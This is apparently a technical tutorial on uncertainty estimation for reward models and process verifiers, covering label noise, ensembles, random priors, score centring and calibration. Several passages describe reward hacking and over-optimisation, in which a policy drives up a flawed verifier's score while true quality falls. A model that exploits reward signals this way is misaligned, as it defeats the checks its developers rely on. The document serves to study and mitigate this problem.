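# Estimating the uncertainty of learned reward models and reasoning verifiers

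## What a learned verifier scores and how the score can be wrong

A learned verifier is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's output. It takes a question and a full or partial answer, and returns a number that should reflect how good the text is or how likely it is to be correct. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy. A policy can write hundreds of different answers to one question and people can read only a few of them, so the verifier's score often determines which answer reaches the user, which line of reasoning continues and which behaviour further training strengthens.

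A learned verifier's score is an estimate and can be wrong. An uncertainty estimate, such as a variance or a range, accompanies the score and should be large where the score is likely to be far off. Building or judging one requires knowing what the score estimates, because verifiers that look alike can estimate different things.

### Reward models, outcome verifiers and process reward models

A reward model gives a whole answer one number and usually learns from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to scores. In the notation of *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward-model uncertainty, the probability that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$ is

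$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

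with $y^+$ the preferred answer of each pair and $y^-$ the other. Only differences between scores enter the loss. Adding a constant to every score, or even a different constant for each prompt, changes no predicted preference. A reward of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and no observed frequency exists to compare it with. What one can check is the predicted preference for a pair.

An outcome verifier is easier to check. When a question has a known answer, each sampled solution gets the label 1 if its final answer matches and 0 otherwise, and the verifier learns to predict the probability that the label is 1. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, $-[y\log f + (1-y)\log(1-f)]$ for label $y$ and prediction $f$. If the verifier gives 0.8 to a thousand solutions, about eight hundred of them should have the correct final answer.

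A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution. Its input at step $t$ is the prefix, which is the problem and the reasoning up to and including that step. The step labels may come from people, another language model acting as judge, or repeated attempts to finish the solution. If a task requires one score per solution, the developer has to combine the step scores, for instance by taking their minimum or product.

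Any of these verifiers can also write a judgement before giving its verdict. The score is then the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" rather than "No" at the end, averaged over several sampled judgements. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained outcome and step verifiers, each with and without written judgements, and compared them in 14 subject areas. In mathematics, the step verifiers that output only a score beat their outcome counterparts, as earlier work had found. Across the wider range of subjects, these two score-only types performed about equally well. Verifiers that wrote step-by-step verdicts did badly, and those that wrote one judgement of the whole answer did best. Lee and colleagues attribute the weakness of step scoring to noise in automatically generated labels and to errors that compound as solutions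 grow longer, including solutions that recover from an early mistake.

### What the scores decide

In best-of-N, the policy writes $N$ complete answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Beam search scores partial answers as the policy writes them. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, in which the system holds $K$ prefixes, the policy proposes $M$ next steps for each, the PRM scores all $K \times M$ extensions, and the system keeps the best $K$. With $K = M = 8$, the values in the paper's experiments, the system discards 56 of 64 candidates at every step, so one undeserved low score early on can permanently eliminate a good line of reasoning.

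In reinforcement learning the score becomes the reward, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three current sources of reward: human feedback, answers that a program can check, and rubrics, whose criteria a language model assesses one by one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that learned verifiers help even with checkable answers, when a correct response has an unexpected form or the final result gives little information about where the reasoning failed.

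An accurate step score can still be the wrong reward to maximise, and estimating its uncertainty does not fix this. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that rewarding a policy with the success probability of each step can leave it worse than the best available policy. Rewarding the advantage, the amount by which a step beats the policy's average from that point, preserves the best policy. *PRPO* (2026) similarly argues that training on step scores alone can collapse even if the scores are perfect.

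All these uses pick out high scores, and a score can be high because the answer is good or because the verifier has overrated it. Over-optimisation is selecting or training so hard on a verifier's score that the score rises while true quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which a higher learned reward strictly lowers the true reward. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality typically stops improving and then declines. An imperfect verifier does not always cause over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but best-of-N does no harm at any $N$ because the answers are still ranked correctly. The dangerous errors are overestimates on the answers that optimisation favours, so these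 are the most important ones for an uncertainty estimate to flag.

### Step labels and their sampling noise

Paying people to mark every step is expensive, so most PRM training data comes from rollouts. A rollout is one sampled continuation of a prefix to a final answer. The policy produces $N$ rollouts from the prefix, a program counts the $K$ that end correctly, and $K/N$ becomes the label. This label estimates the success probability, which is the chance that this policy reaches the correct answer from this prefix.

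The rollouts are independent trials with two outcomes, so $K$ follows a binomial distribution. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, draw the consequences. For a true success probability $p$, the label is right on average, its variance is $p(1-p)/N$, and no other unbiased estimate from the same $N$ outcomes has a smaller variance. Take 12 successes in 16 rollouts. The label is 0.75 and its standard error is

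$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{16}} \approx 0.11.$$

A rough 95% range is 0.54 to 0.96. With eight rollouts, a common number in the literature, the standard error at the same success rate is 0.15. Halving that error takes four times as many rollouts, and eight rollouts for each step of a ten-step solution already require 80 generated continuations. Sun and colleagues get some of the added precision with less computation by combining each step's rollouts with those from the following step. In their simulation, an estimate from eight rollouts then has about the same variance as an ordinary estimate from ten.

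The standard error formula fails when the estimated success rate is 0 or 1. Sixteen successes in sixteen samples give an estimated standard error of zero, but a prefix with a true success probability of 0.9 produces that result 19% of the time, so a label of 1.00 is no more certain than a label of 0.95.

### Labels that more rollouts do not correct

Increasing $N$ reduces the sampling noise in the labels but does not remove a second source of error. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish the correctness of a step from the chance of reaching the right answer after it, which is what a rollout measures and which also depends on the policy that completes the solution. A strong policy may correct a wrong step and reach the right answer, so the wrong step gets a high label. A weak policy may make a mistake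 after a correct step, so the correct step gets a low label.

These cases are common. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared human step labels with labels from the rollouts of each of seven models. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. Size did not help, since a general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1% and a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. When a language-model judge removed rollouts in which the model explicitly took back the step being labelled, agreement rose to at most 71.0%.

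*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout-based labels with human ones on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first mistake. It ran eight rollouts per step with four models. Labels that placed the first mistake too early clustered on questions the rollout model could seldom solve. For the stronger Qwen model, labels that placed it too late clustered on questions the model usually solved, where it could correct the mistakes in the solution. For the Llama model, these late labels were spread more evenly. The labelling errors therefore depend on the question's difficulty and the model's ability, and a verifier trained on such labels learns them as a pattern.

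Zhang and colleagues measured how the choice of labels affects a verifier by training PRMs on three sets of step labels. They tested each PRM on finding the first mistake in ProcessBench solutions and on choosing among eight answers from a policy. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
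|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests. The best-of-8 differences are small, and a plain majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. The human labels also cover a different set of solutions, so only the first two rows isolate the effect of labelling. Still, a plausible cause of the reversal is that best-of-N counts only the answer, and policies often reach right answers through flawed steps, especially on hard problems. A verifier that marks down those steps, as it was designed to do, therefore scores lower on best-of-N.

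This explains an apparent conflict in the literature. Sun and colleagues conclude that rollout labels have high variance but no bias, while Zhang, Xie and Ding find heavy systematic error. Both findings hold because they concern different targets. The label $K/N$ is an unbiased estimate of the success probability of the policy that did the rollouts, but a biased estimate of the step's correctness. Uncertainty estimates also depend on the target, so one that is excellent for success probability can badly mislead a user who reads the score as "this step is correct".

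How to combine step scores also depends on what each score estimates. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, a product or a minimum makes sense. If each is already a forecast of the final outcome, multiplying them counts the same risk several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and minimum suited those trained on human or judge labels. Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between such rules in tests where a language model had labelled the steps.

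Thresholding the rollout results also changes what the verifier's score estimates. Zhang and colleagues trained better verifiers with "hard" labels, which count a step as correct if any of eight rollouts succeeds, than with the fraction $K/N$ of successful rollouts, after filtering out cases where a judge disagreed about where the error was. If a prefix has a success probability of 0.2, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is $1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83$. A verifier that learned hard labels perfectly would score that prefix 0.83, and a reader who interpreted the score as a success probability would overestimate it by a factor of about four.

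Human and rubric-based scores can also have this fault, because the criteria may be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes defects in the rubric from verifier failure, in which the training verifier credits an answer that a panel of stronger verifiers rejects on the same rubric. When training used a stronger verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges without the rubric preferred the policy from before training. A criterion can miss what people care about even when all verifiers agree that an answer meets it.

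### The verifier's error and the change of policy

Suppose the labels are sound. The verifier has still seen a limited number of them, its training may have stopped early or settled on a poor solution, and a new problem may resemble nothing in the data. More relevant examples would reduce this error. A further source of error lies outside the verifier altogether. The policy that produced the training rollouts, $\pi_1$, is often not the policy whose work the verifier scores in use, $\pi_2$. For a prefix $c$, write $r(c)$ for the score and $q^{\pi}(c)$ for the success probability under policy $\pi$. Then

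$$r(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c) = \big[r(c) - q^{\pi_1}(c)\big] + \big[q^{\pi_1}(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c)\big].$$

The identity comes from *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to motivate a Bayesian PRM. The first bracket is the verifier's error about the old policy, and the second is the difference in ability between the two policies. Suppose a prefix has a success probability of 0.75 under the large model that made the labels and 0.40 under the small model now in use, and the verifier gives it 0.80. The total error is 0.40, of which 0.05 comes from the verifier and 0.35 from the change of policy. The two parts can also cancel. A score of 0.45 would be only 0.05 too high for the small model, because the verifier's underestimate of 0.30 for the large model would offset most of the difference between the policies.

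Qiao and colleagues looked for each part of the error in a PRM for problems with images. With the rollout policy unchanged, the PRM's errors on familiar problem sets were spread around zero, and its errors on a held-out geometry set were substantially larger. They then measured success with rollouts from a smaller model, 16 per prefix. The PRM's scores were too high on familiar problems and overestimated success by even more on unfamiliar ones. Sixteen rollouts leave a standard error of up to 0.125 in each measured success rate, which widens the spread of the errors but cannot bias them in one direction. Both the problems and the policy changed on the unfamiliar set, so the policy change alone does not explain the larger bias there.

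Park and colleagues compared the scores of one widely used PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with measured success rates for different policies on the same 500 mathematics questions. The mean squared gap between score and success rate was 0.10 when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions and 0.24 when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did. In both cases, most of the gap came from scores that were too high. On competition problems, the gap for the Qwen model's solutions rose to 0.29. Part of this gap arises because Zhang and colleagues trained the PRM on hard labels to judge whether steps are correct, rather than to predict the success rate. A correct first step on a very hard problem should score high for correctness even if the policy is unlikely to solve the problem.

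The second bracket makes uncertainty particularly hard to estimate because a PRM usually sees the prefix but not which policy will continue it. Ten verifiers trained on rollouts from the same strong policy can agree closely and be right about that policy, yet all overrate a weak one. Detecting the shift requires rollouts from the new policy. The policy changes constantly during reinforcement learning, and *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a procedure that collects rollouts from the current policy and retrains the PRM on them in every round.

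### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Even a perfect verifier could not say whether the next rollout will succeed, only how probable it is. Uncertainty from chance in the outcome itself is aleatoric, and more training data would not remove it. Uncertainty from limited data or an imperfectly learned model is epistemic, and more relevant data would reduce it. The law of total variance separates them. Let $Y$ be 1 if a rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $p_\theta$ be the success probability according to a verifier with parameters $\theta$, where $\theta$ ranges over the verifiers that the training data leave plausible. Then

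$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[p_\theta\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Take three equally plausible verifiers that give a prefix 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.7, so the total variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The aleatoric part is the average of $0.9 \times 0.1$, $0.9 \times 0.1$ and $0.7 \times 0.3$, that is $(0.09 + 0.09 + 0.21)/3 = 0.13$. The epistemic part is the variance of the three scores around their mean, $(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16)/3 = 0.08$. (The sum works only when one divides by three. Software that divides by two, as the usual sample variance does, reports 0.12 for the same disagreement.)

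If all three verifiers instead give 0.7, the mean and the total uncertainty of 0.21 stay the same, but all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. A single verifier that outputs 0.7 looks the same in both cases, even though they call for different responses. When the verifiers disagree, labelling more prefixes of this kind would probably settle which one is right, whereas when they all give 0.7, it would confirm that the policy succeeds seven times in ten.

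Both parts depend on which verifiers are in the set. If all three learned from the same faulty labels, they may agree on 0.7 for a prefix whose true success probability is 0.2, and the formula returns an epistemic part of zero. A low epistemic part indicates that the verifiers agree, but whether it also indicates accuracy depends on how differently they could have turned out.

With reward models, the random outcome is a person's choice between two answers. *RewardUQ* makes the common assumption that each answer has one fixed reward and that only the choice is random, with its probability given by the Bradley–Terry model. Any uncertainty about the reward is then epistemic. Some other work also lets the reward vary randomly, which pulls predicted preferences towards 50%. Two published "reward variances" may therefore refer to different quantities, so a reader has to check the statistical model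 behind each before comparing them.

### Measures of a score and of its uncertainty

Three measures test the scores as probabilities. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. The positive Brier score counts only predictions that are too high, as the mean of $\max(\text{prediction} - \text{outcome},\, 0)^2$. For example, a prediction of 0.9 when the true value is 0.6 adds 0.09 to both scores before averaging, while swapping the two values adds 0.09 to the Brier score only. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups similar predictions into bins and averages the absolute gap between each bin's mean prediction and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

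Two more measures test the uncertainty estimate. The first is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for detecting mistakes, which is the probability that a randomly chosen mistake of the verifier has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct judgement. It is 0.5 for a useless estimate and 1 for one that separates mistakes from correct judgements perfectly. The second is the error rate on the cases that remain after discarding the most uncertain ones, such as the top 20%. This rate should fall as more cases are discarded, and fall further than if the same share were discarded at random.

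Brier scores from different studies are comparable only if they are computed against the same kind of outcome. If the true success probability is 0.75, a prediction of 0.75 scores $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.19$ on average against single outcomes of 0 or 1. The same prediction scores 0.012 on average against success rates from 16 rollouts, because averaging the rollouts reduces the sampling noise in the label.

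### Why calibration and ranking come apart

Calibration measures how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, while ranking concerns only the order of the scores. Park and colleagues point out that best-of-N and beam search need only the order, since any strictly increasing function of the true success probability leads to the same choices. For example, taking square roots turns probabilities of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.49 into scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which are all far too high but leave the best answer on top. Calibration matters when a system uses the score as a probability. A system that samples until it has a 99% chance of at least one correct answer needs 113 attempts at a success probability of 0.04, but it would stop after 21 if it used the score of 0.2 instead.

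The reverse failure, good calibration without the ability to choose between answers, is easier to miss because the verifier does well on the usual measures. A verifier that gives every answer 0.6, on a test where 60% of answers are right, has an ECE of zero but cannot rank any answer above another. In a less obvious case, half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 10% right. A verifier that gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated, and it separates right from wrong across the pooled answers with an AUROC of 0.90. But best-of-N compares answers to the same question, which all have the same score, so it picks at random. Testing whether a verifier can choose answers therefore requires measuring its ranking within each question.

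## Training several verifiers and measuring their disagreement

The most common way to estimate a verifier's epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, which means training the verifier several times, and measure how much the members' scores differ. The scores should be similar when the training data are enough to determine the right score, and vary more when the data aren't.

For $K$ members with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, *RewardUQ* uses the mean as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty:

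$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

For a PRM, the prefix $c$ replaces $(x,y)$. Some systems use the lowest member's score instead of the mean, or subtract a multiple of the variance from it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes both rules for reinforcement learning.

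When an ensemble has few members, $u$ is a rough estimate. If the members' scores follow a normal distribution, the standard error of $u$ is about 46% of the true spread with three members, 23% with ten and 16% with twenty. An ensemble of three therefore cannot reliably distinguish an input with a spread of 0.10 from one with a spread of 0.15.

### From full copies to small heads

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used a compute-intensive method to build their ensemble. They started each member as a copy of the same pretrained language model, gave it a new final layer with random weights, and then trained all its layers. For each member, they also randomly assigned every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, which stayed fixed throughout training. Each member therefore learned from about half of the comparisons, and any two members shared about a quarter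 of all comparisons. This is a form of bootstrapping, which means training on random resamples of the data to see how much the result depends on particular examples. The drawback is that each member has fewer distinct examples to learn from. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) also uses bootstrapping, with three reward models of 1.7 billion parameters each.

Using a separate LoRA adapter for each ensemble member requires training far fewer weights than using a separate full model for each. The pretrained weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. At rank 16, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The ensemble in *RewardUQ* has eight rank-16 adapters, each with its own linear output layer. Each adapter changes the network's internal features, so scoring an answer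 still takes one pass through the network per member.

Several small heads can share one network, which avoids the repeated passes. Each head turns the same embedding $z$, the network's final representation of the text, into a score. *RewardUQ* tests 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses ten linear heads with 2,048 weights each on a frozen two-billion-parameter model. This ensemble takes up 9.34 GB, compared with about 90 GB for ten full copies of the model.

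The shared network can also be trained together with its heads. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this design, with three linear heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The lowest of the three scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning. A larger reward model, used as a substitute for human judgement, rated the resulting policy about as highly as one trained against three separate reward models. The multi-head model needed one epoch of reward training, compared with the three used for the separate models.

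That result concerns the policy and does not show that the heads disagree where they are wrong. Ahmed and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving had found only a weak relation between disagreement and error in an earlier ensemble. They describe that ensemble as heads on a shared network, but Gleave and Irving started each member from the same pretrained model and fine-tuned all of its layers.

### Why members agree when they are wrong

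For a prefix with success probability $q$, the members' average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(r_k - q)^2 = (\bar r - q)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(r_k - \bar r)^2.$$

The average squared error of an ensemble's members is the squared error of their mean score plus their disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores. Measuring disagreement therefore does not reveal the error of the mean. Suppose three members score a prefix 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88, and its success probability is 0.40. Their average squared error is 0.195, and disagreement accounts for 0.001 of it.

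*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures a similar split for language models' next-token predictions. Its fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in parameters lowers disagreement by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family, and the error that disagreement misses by 32% to 53%. Larger models disagree less, although their disagreement accounts for a larger share of the error. A threshold on $u$ chosen for a small verifier may therefore be far too high for a large one.

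In the same experiments, models that shared more of their training before separating disagreed less, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that this limits LoRA ensembles. Most verifier ensembles are an extreme case, because their members share all of their pretraining. The measurements come from language models, so the exact rates may not carry over to verifiers. However, Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward model ensembles were more effective when each member had its own pretraining run.

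Heads on a frozen network also share their features. If head $k$ is linear, with score $\theta_k^\top z$, the squared disagreement is $u^2 = z^\top S z$, where $S$ is the sample covariance matrix of the heads' weights. The text affects $u^2$ only through its embedding $z$. If the network maps a sound proof and a flawed one to nearly the same embedding, every head gives them nearly the same score, and adding heads does not reveal that the network has failed to separate them.

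Linear heads trained on the same data can also converge to the same solution. On frozen features the preference loss is convex, and with enough noisy comparisons it has a single minimum, which the heads reach from any starting weights if they train for long enough. Banerjee and colleagues trained their heads for only half an epoch at a low learning rate. They attribute the disagreement to limited data and random optimisation, but some of it may come from differences in starting weights that longer training would have removed.

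Shared labelling errors are a further cause, and bootstrapping does not expose them, because every resample contains the same systematic error.

### Random starting points and random priors

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) demonstrates the problem on simple regression data. Networks with different random starts all fit the data exactly and show almost no disagreement, even far from the data. Bootstrapping helps when the targets vary, but if every observed target is zero, every resample contains only zeros and the networks again agree far beyond the data. Similarly, if a kind of step was always labelled correct in a PRM's training data, no resample contains a counterexample, so all ensemble members may confidently approve such steps in a subject where such steps are often wrong.

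One remedy is to pull each head towards its own random starting weights during training. In *RewardUQ*, the loss for head $k$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_k) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\big\lVert \theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{init}} \big\rVert^2 + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_k(x_i,y_i^+) + r_k(x_i,y_i^-)\big)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the preference loss, $d$ is the number of weights in the head, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two added terms. The $\lambda$ term is the pull, and the $\gamma$ term centres the scores, as explained below.

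A small example shows why the pull works. Suppose an embedding has two features, $a$ and $b$, and all training comparisons are between answers that differ only in $a$. Three linear heads each learn a weight of about 1 on $a$. The data contain no information about $b$, so the pull keeps the weights on $b$ at their random starting values, say −0.6, 0.1 and 0.8. For an answer with $a=1$ and $b=0$, all three heads give a score of 1. For an answer with $a=1$ and $b=2$, they give −0.2, 1.2 and 2.6, a standard deviation of 1.4. With ordinary weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, all three heads would have scored this unfamiliar answer 1.

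*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) interprets each random set of starting weights as a draw from a Bayesian prior over reward functions, and training changes that draw only as far as the data require. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) also pulls small heads on a frozen transformer toward their starting weights, to keep the heads diverse as new preference data arrive.

The pull does not always improve the usual measures. When *RewardUQ* tuned its strength, $\lambda$, for a 20-head ensemble, zero was best for two of ten base models. But the tuning used validation data from the same source as the training data, where the pull helps least. A developer who wants the heads to disagree on unfamiliar inputs should use such inputs to choose $\lambda$.

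The other remedy is to give each head a fixed random network, or random prior, whose output is added to the head's own. In the step verifier of Qiao and colleagues, member $m$ gives prefix $c$ the score

$$r_m(c) = \sigma\big(g_m(z) + \lambda_{\text{prior}}\, f_m(z)\big),$$

where $g_m$ is trainable and $f_m$ keeps its random starting weights permanently. Each head has a different $f_m$, and $g_m$ has to learn whatever correction makes the sum fit the labels. With plenty of data, the corrections cancel the differences between the priors. With little data, nothing cancels them and the scores diverge. The 20 heads, their priors and a small network that learns how to weight the members add only 0.48% to the parameters of the original PRM.

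Qiao and colleagues varied the strength of the prior and measured the accuracy of best-of-16 selection, averaged over four sets of problems with images. Accuracy was 55.2% at $\lambda_{\text{prior}} = 0.1$, 55.9% at 1, 56.5% at 10 and 56.1% at 50. A weak prior leaves the heads too similar, and a very strong one adds noise that training does not fully correct. The number of heads mattered less: accuracy was 56.1% with 10 heads, 56.5% with 20 and 56.6% with 100. These differences are small, and selection accuracy depends on the whole method, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the heads' disagreement measures uncertainty.

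### Centring the scores of reward models

Outcome verifiers and PRMs predict probabilities, so the scores from an ensemble's members share a scale. Reward models trained on comparisons have no shared zero point, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the preference loss. Two members can therefore imply the same preferences with very different scores. In the following example, members A and B score three answers to one prompt. The centred columns show each score minus that member's mean over the three answers, which is 2 for A and 6 for B.

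| Answer | A | B | Standard deviation | A, centred | B, centred | Standard deviation, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 1.4 | 1 | −1 | 1.4 |

Both members score answer 1 one point above answer 2, which gives a 73% predicted probability that answer 1 is preferred. They disagree only about answer 3, which A ranks first and B ranks last. Yet answer 3 has the smallest raw standard deviation, so a system that used this measure to avoid uncertain answers would choose it. After centring, answer 3 has the largest standard deviation.

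The $\gamma$ term in the loss above centres the scores during training by pushing the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* calls this a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. If the members are already trained, one can subtract each member's mean score over the candidate answers to the same prompt, as in the table. Subtracting a single mean per member over many prompts is less effective, because the constants can differ from prompt to prompt. One can also compute the standard deviation across members of the score difference between two answers, because the constants cancel in the difference.

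Banerjee and colleagues used score differences to check whether their ten heads differed by more than constants. The variance across heads of the raw scores for preferred answers averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. If the heads had differed only by constants, the variance of the score difference between preferred and rejected answers would have been zero. That variance was substantial on all four sets, so the heads did differ in their preferences.

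Centring should not remove differences in scale, because they reflect real disagreement. If one member scores an answer one point above the alternative and another member scores it three points above, they predict that it will be preferred 73% and 95% of the time, respectively.

### Heads that predict a mean and a variance

A single verifier can also output a spread of its own. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained a reward model on numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute, the head predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and training makes the observed rating $R$ as probable as possible under a normal distribution. Up to a constant, the loss is

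$$\log s + \frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2s^2}.$$

For a given input, the best value of $s^2$ is the average squared distance between the ratings and $\mu$. If half of the raters give an answer 2 and half give it 4, the best prediction is $\mu = 3$ and $s = 1$, and a thousand more ratings split the same way would change neither value. The predicted variance is therefore mostly aleatoric, though a network that fits the ratings badly also produces large distances. On an input unlike the training data, no rating has constrained $s$, so the network may output a small or large value.

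To measure epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues trained three such models with different random seeds and took the largest gap between any two of their rewards. For example, the three models might predict means of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 for one answer, each with $s = 1$, and means of 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 for another, each with $s = 0.5$. The smaller $s$ suggests less uncertainty about the second answer. But the variance of the three means (dividing by three) is 0.007 for the first answer and 1.5 for the second. The uncertainty is therefore mostly aleatoric for the first answer and mostly epistemic for the second.

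The training loss determines what the predicted spread means. Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a random score from the predicted distribution and minimising its squared distance from the rating. On average, that loss equals $(\mu - R)^2 + s^2$, which is lowest at $s = 0$ however much the raters disagree. The predicted spread shrank to about 0.01. But this version scored 89.9 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the version trained with the other loss from the same starting model scored 87.6. Choosing by accuracy alone would have selected the version with the less informative variance. Lou and colleagues used the other loss for their uncertainty experiments.

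*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) trains several heads on one network, each predicting a mean and a variance for the score. Each training example goes to one randomly chosen head, so the heads learn from different data. At inference, all heads score the answer, and the main score is the mean from the head with the smallest predicted variance. Because training uses a squared-error loss on sampled scores, the variance is better understood as a measure of the head's familiarity with the input than of disagreement among raters.

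The evidence that these measures detect unfamiliar inputs is weak. Lou and colleagues compared training examples with multiplication problems such as 233 × 6124, and both the predicted variances and the gaps between models were larger for the multiplication problems. The appendix lists three of these problems, all with correct answers. The comparison shows that the models respond differently to arithmetic than to their training data, but it does not test whether high uncertainty marks a wrong score. In a more informative test on 2,000 held-out prompts, accuracy rose when they discarded the most uncertain answers, although these prompts resembled the training data.

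### Detecting a collapsed ensemble

An ensemble has collapsed when its members are so similar that their disagreement carries almost no information. The clearest sign is that $u$ is close to zero on every kind of input, relative to the differences in mean score between candidate answers to the same question. If those answers typically differ by 1.5 points, a centred $u$ of 0.02 will almost never affect which one looks best.

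A more useful check, which needs no labels, compares $u$ on held-out examples of the training distribution with $u$ on a clearly different set, such as another subject or the answers of a heavily optimised policy. In a working ensemble, $u$ is usually larger on the different set. Repeating the measurement at several points during training shows where the disagreement comes from. It should fall and then level off on familiar inputs, and fall much less on unfamiliar ones. If it falls towards zero on both, the heads are converging on one solution, and a stronger pull or random prior may keep them apart. If $u$ is high and about equal on both sets, the random starting points probably still dominate the scores, and the heads need more training or a weaker prior.

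Checking whether the members make the same mistakes requires labels. Suppose each of three reward models ranks 20% of test pairs wrongly. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong together on 0.8% of pairs. If all three are wrong together on 18%, they share nine in ten of each member's mistakes and disagree on at most 6% of pairs. The equivalent check for a PRM compares the variance of the members' scores with the squared error of their mean score. That error is measured against success rates estimated from rollouts, and the rollouts' sampling noise is subtracted from it. When the error is many times larger than the variance, the members need different pretrained models, features or labels, because adding more heads of the same kind will not make up the difference.

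## Approximate Bayesian inference in a single verifier

An ensemble gets its spread from several training runs. Bayesian inference looks for a spread within one run, by working out which other parameter values would have explained the training data almost as well. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over the verifier's parameters before training, and updates it with the data $\mathcal{D}$:

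$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'}.$$

The result is the posterior, and the variance of an answer's score under it is the epistemic uncertainty.

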